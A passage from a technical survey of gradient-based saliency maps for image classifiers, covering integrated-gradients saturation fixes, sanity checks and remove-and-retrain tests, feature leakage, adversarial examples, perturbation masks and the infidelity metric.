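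Using probabilities instead of raw scores multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p). This factor makes little difference to the ranking in an ordinary gradient map, but in integrated gradients it reduces the weight of the flat stretch when the probability there is close to 1. According to *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, this can reduce the noise for a confident prediction, but it isn't a general fix because many predictions level off at lower probabilities.

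### Cutting, bending or reweighting the path

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* proposes the simplest fix, which is to keep only the part of the path before the split, so the scores add up to 90% of the change in output. The paper tested the rankings by removing the top-ranked pixels and, separately, the bottom-ranked ones, and measuring the gap between the two effects. For Inception-v3 the gap grew from 0.249 to 0.284, and the other two networks also improved. The paper recommends plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path before relying on the usual map, to check for a long flat stretch.

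Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, replace the sharp cut with a weight. They multiply each gradient by how fast the output is changing at that point, so flat stretches count for almost nothing. In one of their examples, the raw score rises from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path, and their procedure places 31 of its 50 sample points there. They report better results than integrated gradients and the early-stopping method in removal tests. They also say the method keeps the axioms of integrated gradients, but completeness fails with the formula as given. In the two-input network, each input scores 1, for a total of 2, although the output rises by only 1. The ranking may still be good, but one can no longer read the scores as shares of the output.

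Kapishnikov and colleagues change the path instead. Starting from the baseline, their method repeatedly moves the 10% of pixels with the smallest slopes towards their final values, leaving pixels with steep slopes until later. The method still satisfies completeness, and they report better results than other methods in nearly every experiment. More recent path methods include *IG2* (2024), which uses the model's gradients to guide the path, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which adds an image's main structures before its fine detail.

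Weighting the gradients can also make the scores worse. In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) average over baselines spread along the path, which multiplies each gradient by α when the baselines are evenly spread. They prove that this cuts the variance of the scores to a third if the gradient is a smooth signal plus white noise, and they confirm it on three simple functions with artificial noise. But the weight is largest near the image, where a saturated classifier is flat. In the two-input network, each input's score falls from 0.5 to 0.125, a quarter of its former size, while the typical error, the square root of the variance, falls only to 58%. The noise model is also doubtful, because Kamalov and colleagues take it from shattered gradients, and Kapishnikov's gradients did not behave like white noise.

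*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) reports that, averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs, the output along the path was flat at first, then changed rapidly, then levelled off. The paper's method, ERIG, divides the change in output at each step among the pixels, with somewhat larger shares for pixels with steep slopes. No pixel therefore gets credit for a step that leaves the output unchanged. Because the shares depend on squared slopes, they don't distinguish pixels that raise the score from pixels that lower it.

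Myana and colleagues compared the methods on six convolutional and transformer networks. In one test they revealed pixels in ranked order and recorded how quickly the classifier's confidence rose. On the transformer ViT-Base, ERIG scored 0.693 and integrated gradients scored 0.535, where higher is better. An earlier method that also divides up each step's change by squared slopes had already achieved nearly all of this gain, with a score of 0.692. In another test they removed pixels in ranked order, where a larger drop in confidence is better. Kapishnikov's bent path lowered confidence less than ordinary integrated gradients did on all six networks.

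ERIG's larger gains are in how clean and stable the maps look. For the network ResNet101, the largest change in the map when the photograph was slightly altered was about 8,000 times smaller than with integrated gradients. Part of that gap arises because the two methods' scores are on different scales. On a measure that adjusts for scale, the improvement was about 28-fold. Myana and colleagues caution that less noise and more stability do not guarantee a faithful explanation.

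## Testing gradient maps on image classifiers

The best-known critiques of saliency maps test different properties, though people often cite them as if they had all shown the same thing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a map changes when the network changes. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a map stays the same when the network's behaviour is unchanged. Plain gradients do well on both tests, but neither requires knowing which pixels matter. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested whether the highest-scoring pixels are the important ones, and plain gradients often failed.

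### Scrambled networks and shifted inputs

Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the map after each stage with the original. A map that barely changes cannot help debug the network, because it would look much the same if the weights were random. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of training images of digits and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the labels right, which it could do only by memorising them. A map that reflects what a network has learned about digits should look different for a network that has learned nothing general about them.

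Kindermans and colleagues tested a change that should not affect the map. They trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a copy that takes the same images with pixel values shifted to run from −1 to 0. If the shift is m, a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b gets the new bias b − w·m, which cancels the shift exactly. The two networks give the same output for every digit, so their maps should match.

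The tests also include guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer, producing a coarse heatmap.

| Method | Weights scrambled | Labels shuffled | Inputs shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes | Same map |
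| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes | Not tested |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Still covers most of the digit | Same map |
| Gradient times input | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, outline remains | Different map |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, outline remains | Depends on the baseline |

Only plain gradients gave the desired result in all three columns. Guided backpropagation passed the input-shift test but failed the weight test, so a method's result on one test is weak evidence of its result on the other.

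A linear model f(x) = w · x shows why plain gradients pass the weight test. Its gradient is w, so random weights turn the map into white noise. Gradient times input multiplies the same noise by the image, so the image remains visible. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of the network, the bird in one photograph was still visible in the map. The pixel ranking also stayed similar when they ignored the signs of the scores, but with signs included, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost immediately.

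Guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Plain gradients can also highlight edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer and found that the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLU units are active. The set of active units changes at edges, so even an untrained network can produce a gradient map with recognisable outlines.

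Failing the weight test is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task. Its experiments used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to label only one of them. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed from those of a random network. In an ordinary picture with one object, a good explanation and an edge map may both outline that object.

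### Why passing is not enough

Plain gradients pass the input-shift test because adding a constant to an input does not change any slope. For example, the linear model f = 3a + b outputs 13 at a = 1, b = 10. If a is recorded with 5 added to it, the model becomes 3a + b − 15 to compensate, and the output is still 13. The slopes are still 3 and 1, but the gradient-times-input score for a rises from 3 to 18.

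For integrated gradients, a baseline of zeros is a black image to the original network and a white one to the copy, so the maps differ. Setting the baseline to the darkest value in the data makes the maps match, but only for a uniform shift. Kindermans and colleagues also added a faint drawing of a cat to every digit and adjusted the biases to cancel it. The maps from gradient times input then showed a cat, as did those from integrated gradients with either baseline. Adding the same cat to the baseline would restore the original integrated gradients scores exactly, so the formula is not really at fault, but a user would have to know about the shift to make that correction.

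The two-input network with a zero gradient shows that a map can pass both tests and still miss both features that produced the output. At (1, 1), both inputs still score zero after any shift that the biases cancel. Scrambling the weights would often give non-zero slopes, so the map also depends on the network, as it should. The gradient map of a linear image classifier also passes both tests, even though it is identical for a robin and a blank wall.

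Plain gradients also fail a related test. Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. If we add 100 times the brightness of one corner pixel to every class's raw score, all the probabilities stay the same. But the raw-score gradient for that pixel rises by 100, which could make it the brightest pixel in every map. Ordinary training depends only on a network's probabilities, so a network can classify perfectly and still have an arbitrary raw-score map. The gradient of the probability avoids this problem because the added term cancels out.

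### Training a new network on the top-ranked pixels

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") because images with deleted pixels look unlike the training data. The tester deletes the top-ranked pixels from all the images, trains a new network on what is left and measures its accuracy. A large drop suggests the deleted pixels carried information the remaining pixels could not replace. According to Shah and colleagues, plain gradients did no better than a random ranking on this test.

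Shah and colleagues' own version, DiffROAR, compares the two ends of the ranking. They keep only the top k% of pixels in each image, black out the rest, and train a new network. They then do the same with the bottom k% and subtract:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients give a new network more information about the class than those with the largest gradients do.

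They ran the test on four sets of images, averaging over five runs. On photographs of house numbers, the gradients of a small fully connected network scored above zero at every level below 100%. On pictures of clothing, the gradients of a similar network did no better than a random ranking. For residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and on 80,000 larger photographs from ImageNet, the score was negative whenever they kept less than about 40% of the pixels.

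Gradients scored much better after adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small changes designed to fool it. Their scores were positive on all four sets, and training against larger changes raised them further. Shah and colleagues also tried three other convolutional architectures, keeping 20% of the pixels. With standard training the scores were roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, and with adversarial training they were about 15.

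### Objections to retraining

Retraining solves one problem but introduces others, because the test measures the accuracy of a new network instead of the accuracy of the one that produced the map. Shah and colleagues call this the major limitation of their method. The method works only if the new network learns the same features as the original, and they cite evidence that networks with the same architecture tend to. But a new network can learn to use pixels that the original ignored, so the test may measure which pixels carry information about the class instead of which ones the original network used.

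Redundancy makes this worse. If every pixel in an image reveals the label, a new network can reach full accuracy with whichever pixels are left, so the test cannot distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. Both retraining papers include this caveat. Dropping the retraining does not solve the problem. When Shah and colleagues tried it, the fully connected networks passed with either kind of training, but the residual networks still failed after standard training.

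The shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. Suppose a map correctly ranks the strokes of a handwritten 8 at the top, and the tester replaces them with grey. The grey area is now shaped like an 8, which a new network can learn to recognize. The network's accuracy stays high, so the map gets a bad result even though its ranking was correct. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this "class information leakage" and found it significant for popular methods on real data. Its remedy, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes it, is to fill the gaps with noisy estimates so that the new network cannot easily tell which pixels are missing.

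Retraining tests also have a bias towards blurry maps, which *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds with or without that fix. In a CIFAR-10 test in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), the paper's own detailed maps scored slightly worse than smoother maps from two other methods, and blurring the detailed maps closed the gap. This may be because neighbouring pixels are often redundant, so deleting a solid patch removes information that would survive the deletion of scattered pixels. Gradient maps are grainy, so ROAR may underrate them.

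These objections weaken Shah and colleagues' results but don't overturn them. Shah and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with random noise in place of black pixels and got the same results, but a new network can probably recognise noisy pixels too. Graininess could explain a score near zero if the top and bottom pixels were equally scattered, but it does not obviously explain why the bottom pixels did better. Shah and colleagues did not consider the test conclusive, so they built a dataset where they knew which pixels were informative.

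### BlockMNIST

Each BlockMNIST image has two square blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The null block contains the same pattern of lines in every image, so it gives no information about the label. The signal block is at the top in half the images.

Networks trained on these images labelled 99.99% of test images correctly. When Shah and colleagues blacked out the null block, the predicted label stayed the same for almost every image. But the gradient maps of standard networks highlighted both blocks, with digit-like shapes appearing in the null block. The maps of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

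Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps were highlighting where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained networks on images that always had the digit at the top, and the highlighting in the null block disappeared. The accuracy of these networks fell from 100% to about 55% on images with the digit at the bottom, which shows that they had also learned to rely on position.

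They then proved that leakage can occur in a simpler setting. Suppose an input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 and gives the label, and all the others are zero. Training a very wide network with one hidden layer produces, if it converges, a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes. They showed that at least one such classifier has a gradient that is equally large at all of the first five positions and zero at the last five. The gradient therefore separates positions that are sometimes useful from positions that never are, but it cannot pick out the one that determined a given input's label. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

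A function that adds up the first five numbers in its input shows the difference between what would change a score and what produced it. If four of the five numbers are zero, raising any of the five by 0.01 still raises the output by 0.01, although only the nonzero number contributed to the output. Gradient times input gives the right answer in this simple case, because a position that contains zero scores zero.

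The example also suggests why adversarial training helps. Shah and colleagues trained a network to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in every number. The sum cannot withstand such changes, since lowering each of the first five numbers by 0.35 takes it from 1 to −0.75 and reverses the label. A network can do so if values of 0.35 or less have no effect on its output, which is then constant around zero. The gradient at the four empty positions is therefore zero, and the map highlights only the number that gave the label, even though putting a 1 in an empty position would still affect the output.

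### Is leakage the map's fault?

The derivative is correct even where the map shows digit-like shapes in the null block. If a digit can appear in either block, drawing part of one in the null block may well change the class score. Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight, but they object that someone using the map to learn what determined the label could easily conclude that the null block did.

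Methods that use larger input changes had the same problem. In the appendices, Shah and colleagues report that integrated gradients and occlusion also highlighted the null block. So did guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes credit backwards through the layers) and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image). Occlusion can highlight the null block even though blacking out the whole block leaves the label unchanged, because it measures changes in the score, and the score can change while the label stays the same. Occlusion also covered only a small square at a time, which leaves a partly erased pattern that the network never saw in training.

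Other papers attribute leakage to the network. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) treats it as a sign that the network relies on irrelevant features, and tries to reduce it during training. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) edits the network after training instead. With one corrected image, this editing reduced leakage more than fine-tuning on 20 did, with similar or better accuracy. Making a network less responsive to the null block may be sensible, but "relies on" is too strong when the network almost always gives the same label without the block.

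### Sensitivity and importance compared directly

Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024), in *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, accept that gradients measure sensitivity by definition, but question the assumption that sensitivity is the same as importance. Their experiments show that gradients do not necessarily find the features responsible for a prediction.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) uses simulated data, in which the effect of every feature is known, to show how a feature's gradient can differ from its contribution to the prediction. Three features had linear effects, and the gradient gave each a score close to 1 for every data point, no matter how much the feature contributed. SmoothGrad's scores varied less but also failed to reflect each feature's contribution.

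Another feature had a quadratic effect. If the effect is x², a value of −2 contributes +4 to the output, but the slope there is −4. The gradient correctly indicates that raising x slightly would lower the output, but reading it as the feature's contribution gives the wrong sign.

### Recent benchmarks

In results from 2026, plain gradients did not consistently score worse than more elaborate methods. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) reports two sets of results, one of them on photographs of cats and dogs. The top-scoring pixel of the gradient map lay on the object 64% of the time in one set and 73% in the other, compared with 65% and 77% for integrated gradients. When the test revealed pixels in ranked order, plain gradients scored 0.637 and 0.396 and integrated gradients 0.562 and 0.187, where higher is better. Plain gradients led only when their signs were ignored,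 and their scores fell to 0.481 and 0.177 when signs were included.

A network may also use the background of a photograph, so *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on busy scenes unrelated to the label. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) trains networks to respond to a planted pattern, then tests a map by restoring the original pixels wherever the map gives high scores.

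In *AGOP as Explanation*, Katakam (2026) tested plain gradients on two benchmarks with known relevant pixels. XAI-TRIS consists of 8 × 8-pixel images in which a four-pixel shape determines the class. In the second benchmark, based on CLEVR-XAI, a network judges whether metal or rubber objects dominate a computer-generated scene. The table shows how often each method's top-scoring pixel was relevant.

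| Task | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape brightens its pixels | 9% | 67% | 58% | 70% |
| Shape multiplies the background | 7% | 30% | 45% | 10% |
| Shape moves and rotates | 5% | 77% | 76% | 97% |
| Label depends on a combination of pixels (XOR) | 5% | 21% | 33% | 20% |
| Metal or rubber objects | 16% | 28% | 11% | 29% |

Plain gradients beat a random choice on every task. Integrated gradients clearly outperformed plain gradients only when the shape moved and rotated. When the shape multiplied the background, integrated gradients did much worse. Katakam attributes this to the noisy gradients that multiplication creates along the path from the black baseline.

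In the XOR task, a pixel's effect on the label reverses when another pixel changes. Katakam attributes the poor results to the gradients canceling out on average. But a saliency map uses the gradient for a single image, which need not be zero. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are each either 1 or −1, the slope of x₁ × x₂ with respect to either variable averages zero over the four possible inputs but is 1 or −1 at each of them. This may be why the gradient still found a relevant pixel four times as often as chance.

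These figures come from small tests by Katakam, who was proposing a rival method, and the XAI-TRIS network has only 234 parameters. It is also less certain which pixels are relevant in the metal-or-rubber task, because the benchmark counts every object in the scene and the network may use only some of them. In Katakam's deletion and insertion tests on that task, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a random ranking all scored 0.479 for deletion and 0.503 for insertion, even though the two gradient methods' top-scoring pixels fell on an object almost twice as often as the random ranking's did.

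## Invisible and visible changes to an image

Small changes to an image often have almost no effect on a classifier's output, which is why gradient maps miss saturated features. But changes too small to see can flip the predicted label. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually invisibly, to make a network fail. Researchers have known about such images for more than a decade, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision. Both can be true because an image contains many values, and tiny effects can add up across them.

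### Adding up tiny effects

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose these run from 0 to 1 and the raw class score has an average absolute slope of 0.001. An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, so saving the file would lose any smaller change.

| Change | Shift in the score |
|---|---|
| One value moves by one step | 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.000004 |
| Every value moves by one step in its worst direction | 150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59 |

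The second figure is a linear approximation based on the gradient. A drop of 0.59 changes the label if the class was ahead of the next-highest class by less than that.

The direction of a change matters as much as its size. If every value moves one step up or down at random, most of the effects cancel. If the slopes are equal in size, the typical shift is about 0.0015, nearly 400 times smaller than in the worst case, although both altered images differ from the original by the same amount.

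Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general form of this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If n inputs have an average absolute slope of m and each moves by ε in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs. Their "fast gradient sign method" computes the gradient of the loss and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. With ε equal to the smallest step of an 8-bit image, the method changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when the method was applied with a much larger ε of 0.25. People could still read the digits, and the added pattern did not look related to 3s or 7s.

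The gradient is therefore the right tool for finding such changes. They are compatible with saturation, because many tiny slopes can add up to a large total. If every slope is exactly zero, as in the two-input network at (1, 1), the linear estimate is zero however many inputs there are.

Real networks are less linear than the arithmetic assumes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their adversarial versions lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The gradient can still point in a damaging direction, but the actual shift may be far from the predicted 0.59.

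### Patterns that people cannot see

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to a class. They started from random noise and changed it along the gradient until the network gave the class a probability above 0.9. They repeated this many times and estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard ImageNet classifier, the estimate was over 130,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, compared with about 20 for natural images of one class. Most of the resulting images still looked like noise. Because the starting noise already varies in every direction, the count mainly shows that a small change can make a network classify almost any noise as almost any class.

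Tiny, unrestricted pixel changes can have many effects that correspond to nothing a person would call a feature. People are not completely blind to these effects, though. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the machine's label well above chance for most of the adversarial images they saw.

The patterns can also be useful to a classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) picked a random target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image invisibly until a standard network predicted that class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong. But a network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. The alterations might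 have added some visible evidence for the new labels, so they also tried giving every image of one class the same wrong label. Accuracy was still 43.7%, even though the visible features were now evidence for the wrong answer.

Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns "non-robust features", using "feature" for a pattern across many pixels. They accept that some adversarial examples may have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that one cause is interference inside the network between different patterns that share the same units. If this interference were the only cause, adversarial training should reduce the sharing. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that it does not always reduce it, and that the effect depends on how complex the task is relative to the network's capacity.

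Letting all the pixels change at once does not by itself produce a better saliency map. Elliott, Law and Russell (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, point out that if an image and its nearest adversarial example lie on the same linear piece of the classifier, the difference between them points along the gradient, so it gives the same map as the gradient, up to scale. Getting a different map requires larger changes or limits on which changes are allowed.

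### Learning what to delete

Fong and Vedaldi look for the smallest region whose deletion makes the network stop recognising an object. They give each pixel a mask value m between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep), where deleting means blurring the pixel, replacing it with a constant colour or replacing it with noise. Then they adjust the mask to minimise

λ × (total amount deleted) + (class score of the altered image)

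The number λ sets the penalty for deleting more. The procedure follows gradients for 300 steps and recomputes them on the altered image at each step, so it can detect effects that don't show up in the gradients at the original image.

At first, the method found adversarial patterns. One mask drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp shapes in the sky instead of deleting the pole. Fong and Vedaldi fixed this by learning a coarse 28 × 28 mask and enlarging it, penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring values, and shifting the image slightly at random so that the mask could not depend on exact pixel positions. They also preferred blur to constant colours or noise, because those create sharp contrasts more easily.

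The masks revealed some surprising dependencies. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", blurring the spoon lowered the probability of that label more than blurring the jar. The training photographs for that class seem to contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, another method had highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring it raised the class probability from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box chosen from the learned mask lowered the probability sharply. On average, boxes chosen from the masks could be smaller than those chosen using other methods and still suppress a class by 80% to 99%. That comparison favours the masks somewhat, because Fong and Vedaldi had optimised them to suppress the class by blurring. But simplified versions of the masks also worked when constant colours or noise replaced the blur, in a test on 5,000 images.

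The masks did less well at locating objects. Their strongest point fell on the right object 37% of the time, compared with 36% for plain gradients and 45% for occlusion. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected them to do well, because the smallest region that matters may be only part of an object or may lie outside it.

The main objection to blurring or greying out a region, as with other removal tests, is that the result looks unnatural. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) criticizes both masking and blurring for this reason. Recent work instead uses generative models to fill the region with plausible content. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, do this for LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's responses to many perturbed copies of an image. They report more realistic images and better explanations.

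Inpainting has problems of its own. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills the top-ranked patches using a text-to-image model and tests whether the classifier switches to its second choice of class. It leaves out classes that the image model draws badly, and it never replaces more than half the image, because beyond that the model often adds another object. A good image model may also restore what the tester wanted to delete, such as a bicycle's wheel, because a wheel is the most plausible way to fill the gap.

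### Staying inside the perceptual ball

Elliott and colleagues keep the changes tiny but restrict their kind. They suspect that ordinary adversarial changes miss the object partly because some small changes grow enormously as they pass through a network's layers. Their remedy is to penalise changes to the activations in those layers. They look for an altered image that minimises

(margin − T)² + λ′ × (squared change in activations) + λ × (squared change in pixels)

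The margin is the class's score minus the highest other score, so the label changes when the margin falls below zero. Setting the target T to −2 pushes the margin below zero. With λ′ at 10,000 and λ at 1, the penalty falls mainly on the activations. The "perceptual ball" is the set of images whose activations stay close to those of the original. Despite the name, the activations come from the classifier being explained, and the formula uses no human judgement. The saliency map shows how much each pixel changed, usually with some blurring.

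The resulting changes are still invisible at normal contrast, but they concentrate on objects. In one photograph, the map highlights a butterfly but not the flowers around it. The table compares the method with the same procedure without the activation penalty, and with the best of the other methods in each test.

| Test | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
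| Error in drawing a box around the object (lower is better) | 46% | 43% | 44% |
| Score as top pixels are deleted (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Score as top pixels are restored (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Top pixel falls on the object (higher is better) | 81% | 85% | 88% |

The penalty helped in every test, although the unrestricted changes were less badly placed than the most striking pictures suggest. Elliott and colleagues chose some of those pictures because the unrestricted method had failed on them. In the box-drawing test, they also chose which layers to penalise using the first 1,000 of the 2,000 test images, which may make the result look better than it should. The maps did pass the weight-scrambling test, spreading away from the objects as the weights became random.

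Restricting the changes also restricts what an explanation can reveal. If a network amplifies a faint pattern and uses it to choose a label, penalizing that amplification may remove the pattern from the map. Ilyas and colleagues argue that imposing human expectations on explanations hides features "that are 'meaningful' and predictive to standard models". Elliott and colleagues chose their layers by how well the maps located objects, so their settings do reflect a human expectation.

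Which of two altered images is closer to the original can depend on how distance is measured. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to change the classifier's label, for example by turning a cat into a similar dog. They measure the size of the change using the activations of a separate, adversarially trained network. On animal photographs, an older method that penalises pixel differences produced images closer to the originals in pixels, at 0.73 against 1.14 for the new method. By a measure based on another adversarially trained network, the new method's images were closer, at 0.31 against 2.70.

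Zaher and colleagues consider the older method's images adversarial and their own meaningful. A generator alone cannot rule out adversarial examples, because some look like natural images. But the classifiers that Zaher and colleagues explain had only standard training. A distance taken from a robust network steers the search away from brittle patterns even when the classifier relies on them.

### Following natural variation

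A handwritten 3 can slant or thicken and still look like handwriting, but random speckle makes it unlike any normal digit. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023) propose that saliency maps make more visual sense to people the more closely the maps follow the directions in which natural images vary. For small changes to a given image, those directions form its "tangent space".

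Nobody knows these directions exactly for real photographs, so Bordt and colleagues built a dataset where they did. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, on handwritten digits. Its second half turns 10 numbers into an image of 1,024 pixels, and they used it to generate new digits. Differentiating each image with respect to the 10 numbers gives its tangent space. They then trained a classifier on these digits, split each saliency map into a part inside the tangent space and a part at right angles to it, and calculated

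fraction in tangent space = (length of the part inside) / (length of the whole map)

A random map scores about √(10/1,024), or 0.1. Plain gradients averaged 0.31, which means the part outside the tangent space is about three times as long as the part inside. Gradient times input averaged 0.40. The gradients of an adversarially trained network averaged 0.68, which may help explain why such networks did better in removal tests. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and gradient times input scored higher than plain gradients on all six datasets. For real photographs and medical scans, Bordt and colleagues used reconstructed images and an estimated tangent space.

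They also asked people to compare maps. On CIFAR-10, participants thought gradient times input highlighted the object better than the plain gradient in 217 comparisons and worse in 36. However, they may have preferred it because it adds image edges to the map. A comparison on digits supports the hypothesis better. When shown two maps of the same image, people preferred the one with the larger fraction in the tangent space 315 times and the other 143 times.

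A map of only the part of the gradient that follows natural variation can correctly describe how a classifier responds to natural images while hiding its greatest weakness. Suppose images have two pixels, a and b, that are always equal in natural images, and a classifier computes f = 11a − 9b. Its gradient, (11, −9), is the sum of a natural part, (1, 1), and a remainder, (10, −10). Brightening both pixels by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, as the natural part predicts. Raising a and lowering b by 0.1 raises the output by 2, but the natural part predicts no change. Training on natural images wouldn't remove this weakness, because 11a − 9b and a + b are equal on all of them.

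A map can also look sensible without containing any information about the network. In a longer version of the paper, Bordt and colleagues (2022) note that a random map drawn from the tangent space looks structured, although it is unrelated to the classifier. In a remove-and-retrain test on the digits, a ranking based on the tangent space alone beat every explanation method they tried, which is further evidence that retraining tests can favor information about the data over information about the network. They also prove that a classifier can label every test image correctly while its gradients lie in the tangent space for about half the images and at right angles to it for the rest. They therefore treat alignment with the tangent space as necessary for an explanation but not sufficient.

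Researchers disagree about whether an explanation has to reflect the data. Bordt and colleagues think a map with no meaningful relationship to the data is not an explanation, however strongly the model responds to what it highlights. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) considers human interpretability irrelevant when the goal is to uncover how a model decides. In the two-pixel example, the natural part of the gradient is enough to predict responses to small natural changes, but checking for adversarial weaknesses also requires the rest. Projecting the gradient doesn't fix saturation, because a zero gradient is still zero after projection.

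Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can be both faithful and meaningful to people only if training discourages networks from using non-robust features. Adversarial training partly does this, but it produces a different network, and a clearer saliency map of that network does not explain the original network's predictions.

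## Predicting how a model responds to a change of a given size

A saliency map can also serve as a forecast of how far the output will move when a feature changes. Anyone who can run the model can check the forecast by changing the feature and comparing the outputs. Yeh and colleagues proposed infidelity, now a standard metric, in 2019. It measures the average error of these forecasts over a chosen set of changes.

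### Infidelity

Let φ be the list of scores and let I be a random change that we subtract from the input x. Then

infidelity(φ) = average over I of [φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

The term φ · I is the predicted drop in output, calculated by multiplying each feature's score by the amount the feature moves and adding the results. The term in round brackets is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better, and zero means every prediction was right. The tester chooses the distribution of I, and Sarpong and Commey point out that each distribution gives a different metric.

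The one-input function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose gradient violates the sensitivity axiom, outputs 1 at x = 2. For a single downward step from there, the best score is the actual drop in output divided by the size of the step.

| Downward step | New output | Actual drop | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The gradient is 0, which is the best possible score for every step up to 1 but fails for larger steps. If steps of 1 and 2 are equally likely, the best single score is 0.4, which predicts drops of 0.4 and 0.8 when the actual drops are 0 and 1. The infidelity is 0.1 for this score, 0.125 for a score of one half, and 0.5 for the gradient.

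The best scores approach the gradient as single-feature changes shrink to zero. But low infidelity means little for such small changes, because all the forecasts are close to zero. For a step of 0.01 in the example, a score of 0.5 has an infidelity of only 0.000025, although the correct score is 0. Infidelity is therefore useful for comparing explanations under the same changes, but not across different step sizes.

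In the two-input network with a zero gradient, the effect of removing one input depends on whether the other is removed too. Suppose a test starts at (1, 1) and removes the first input, the second input or both, with equal probability. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

| Method | Scores | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or occlusion | 0, 0 | 0.33 |
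| Integrated gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.17 |
| Best possible | 1/3, 1/3 | 0.11 |

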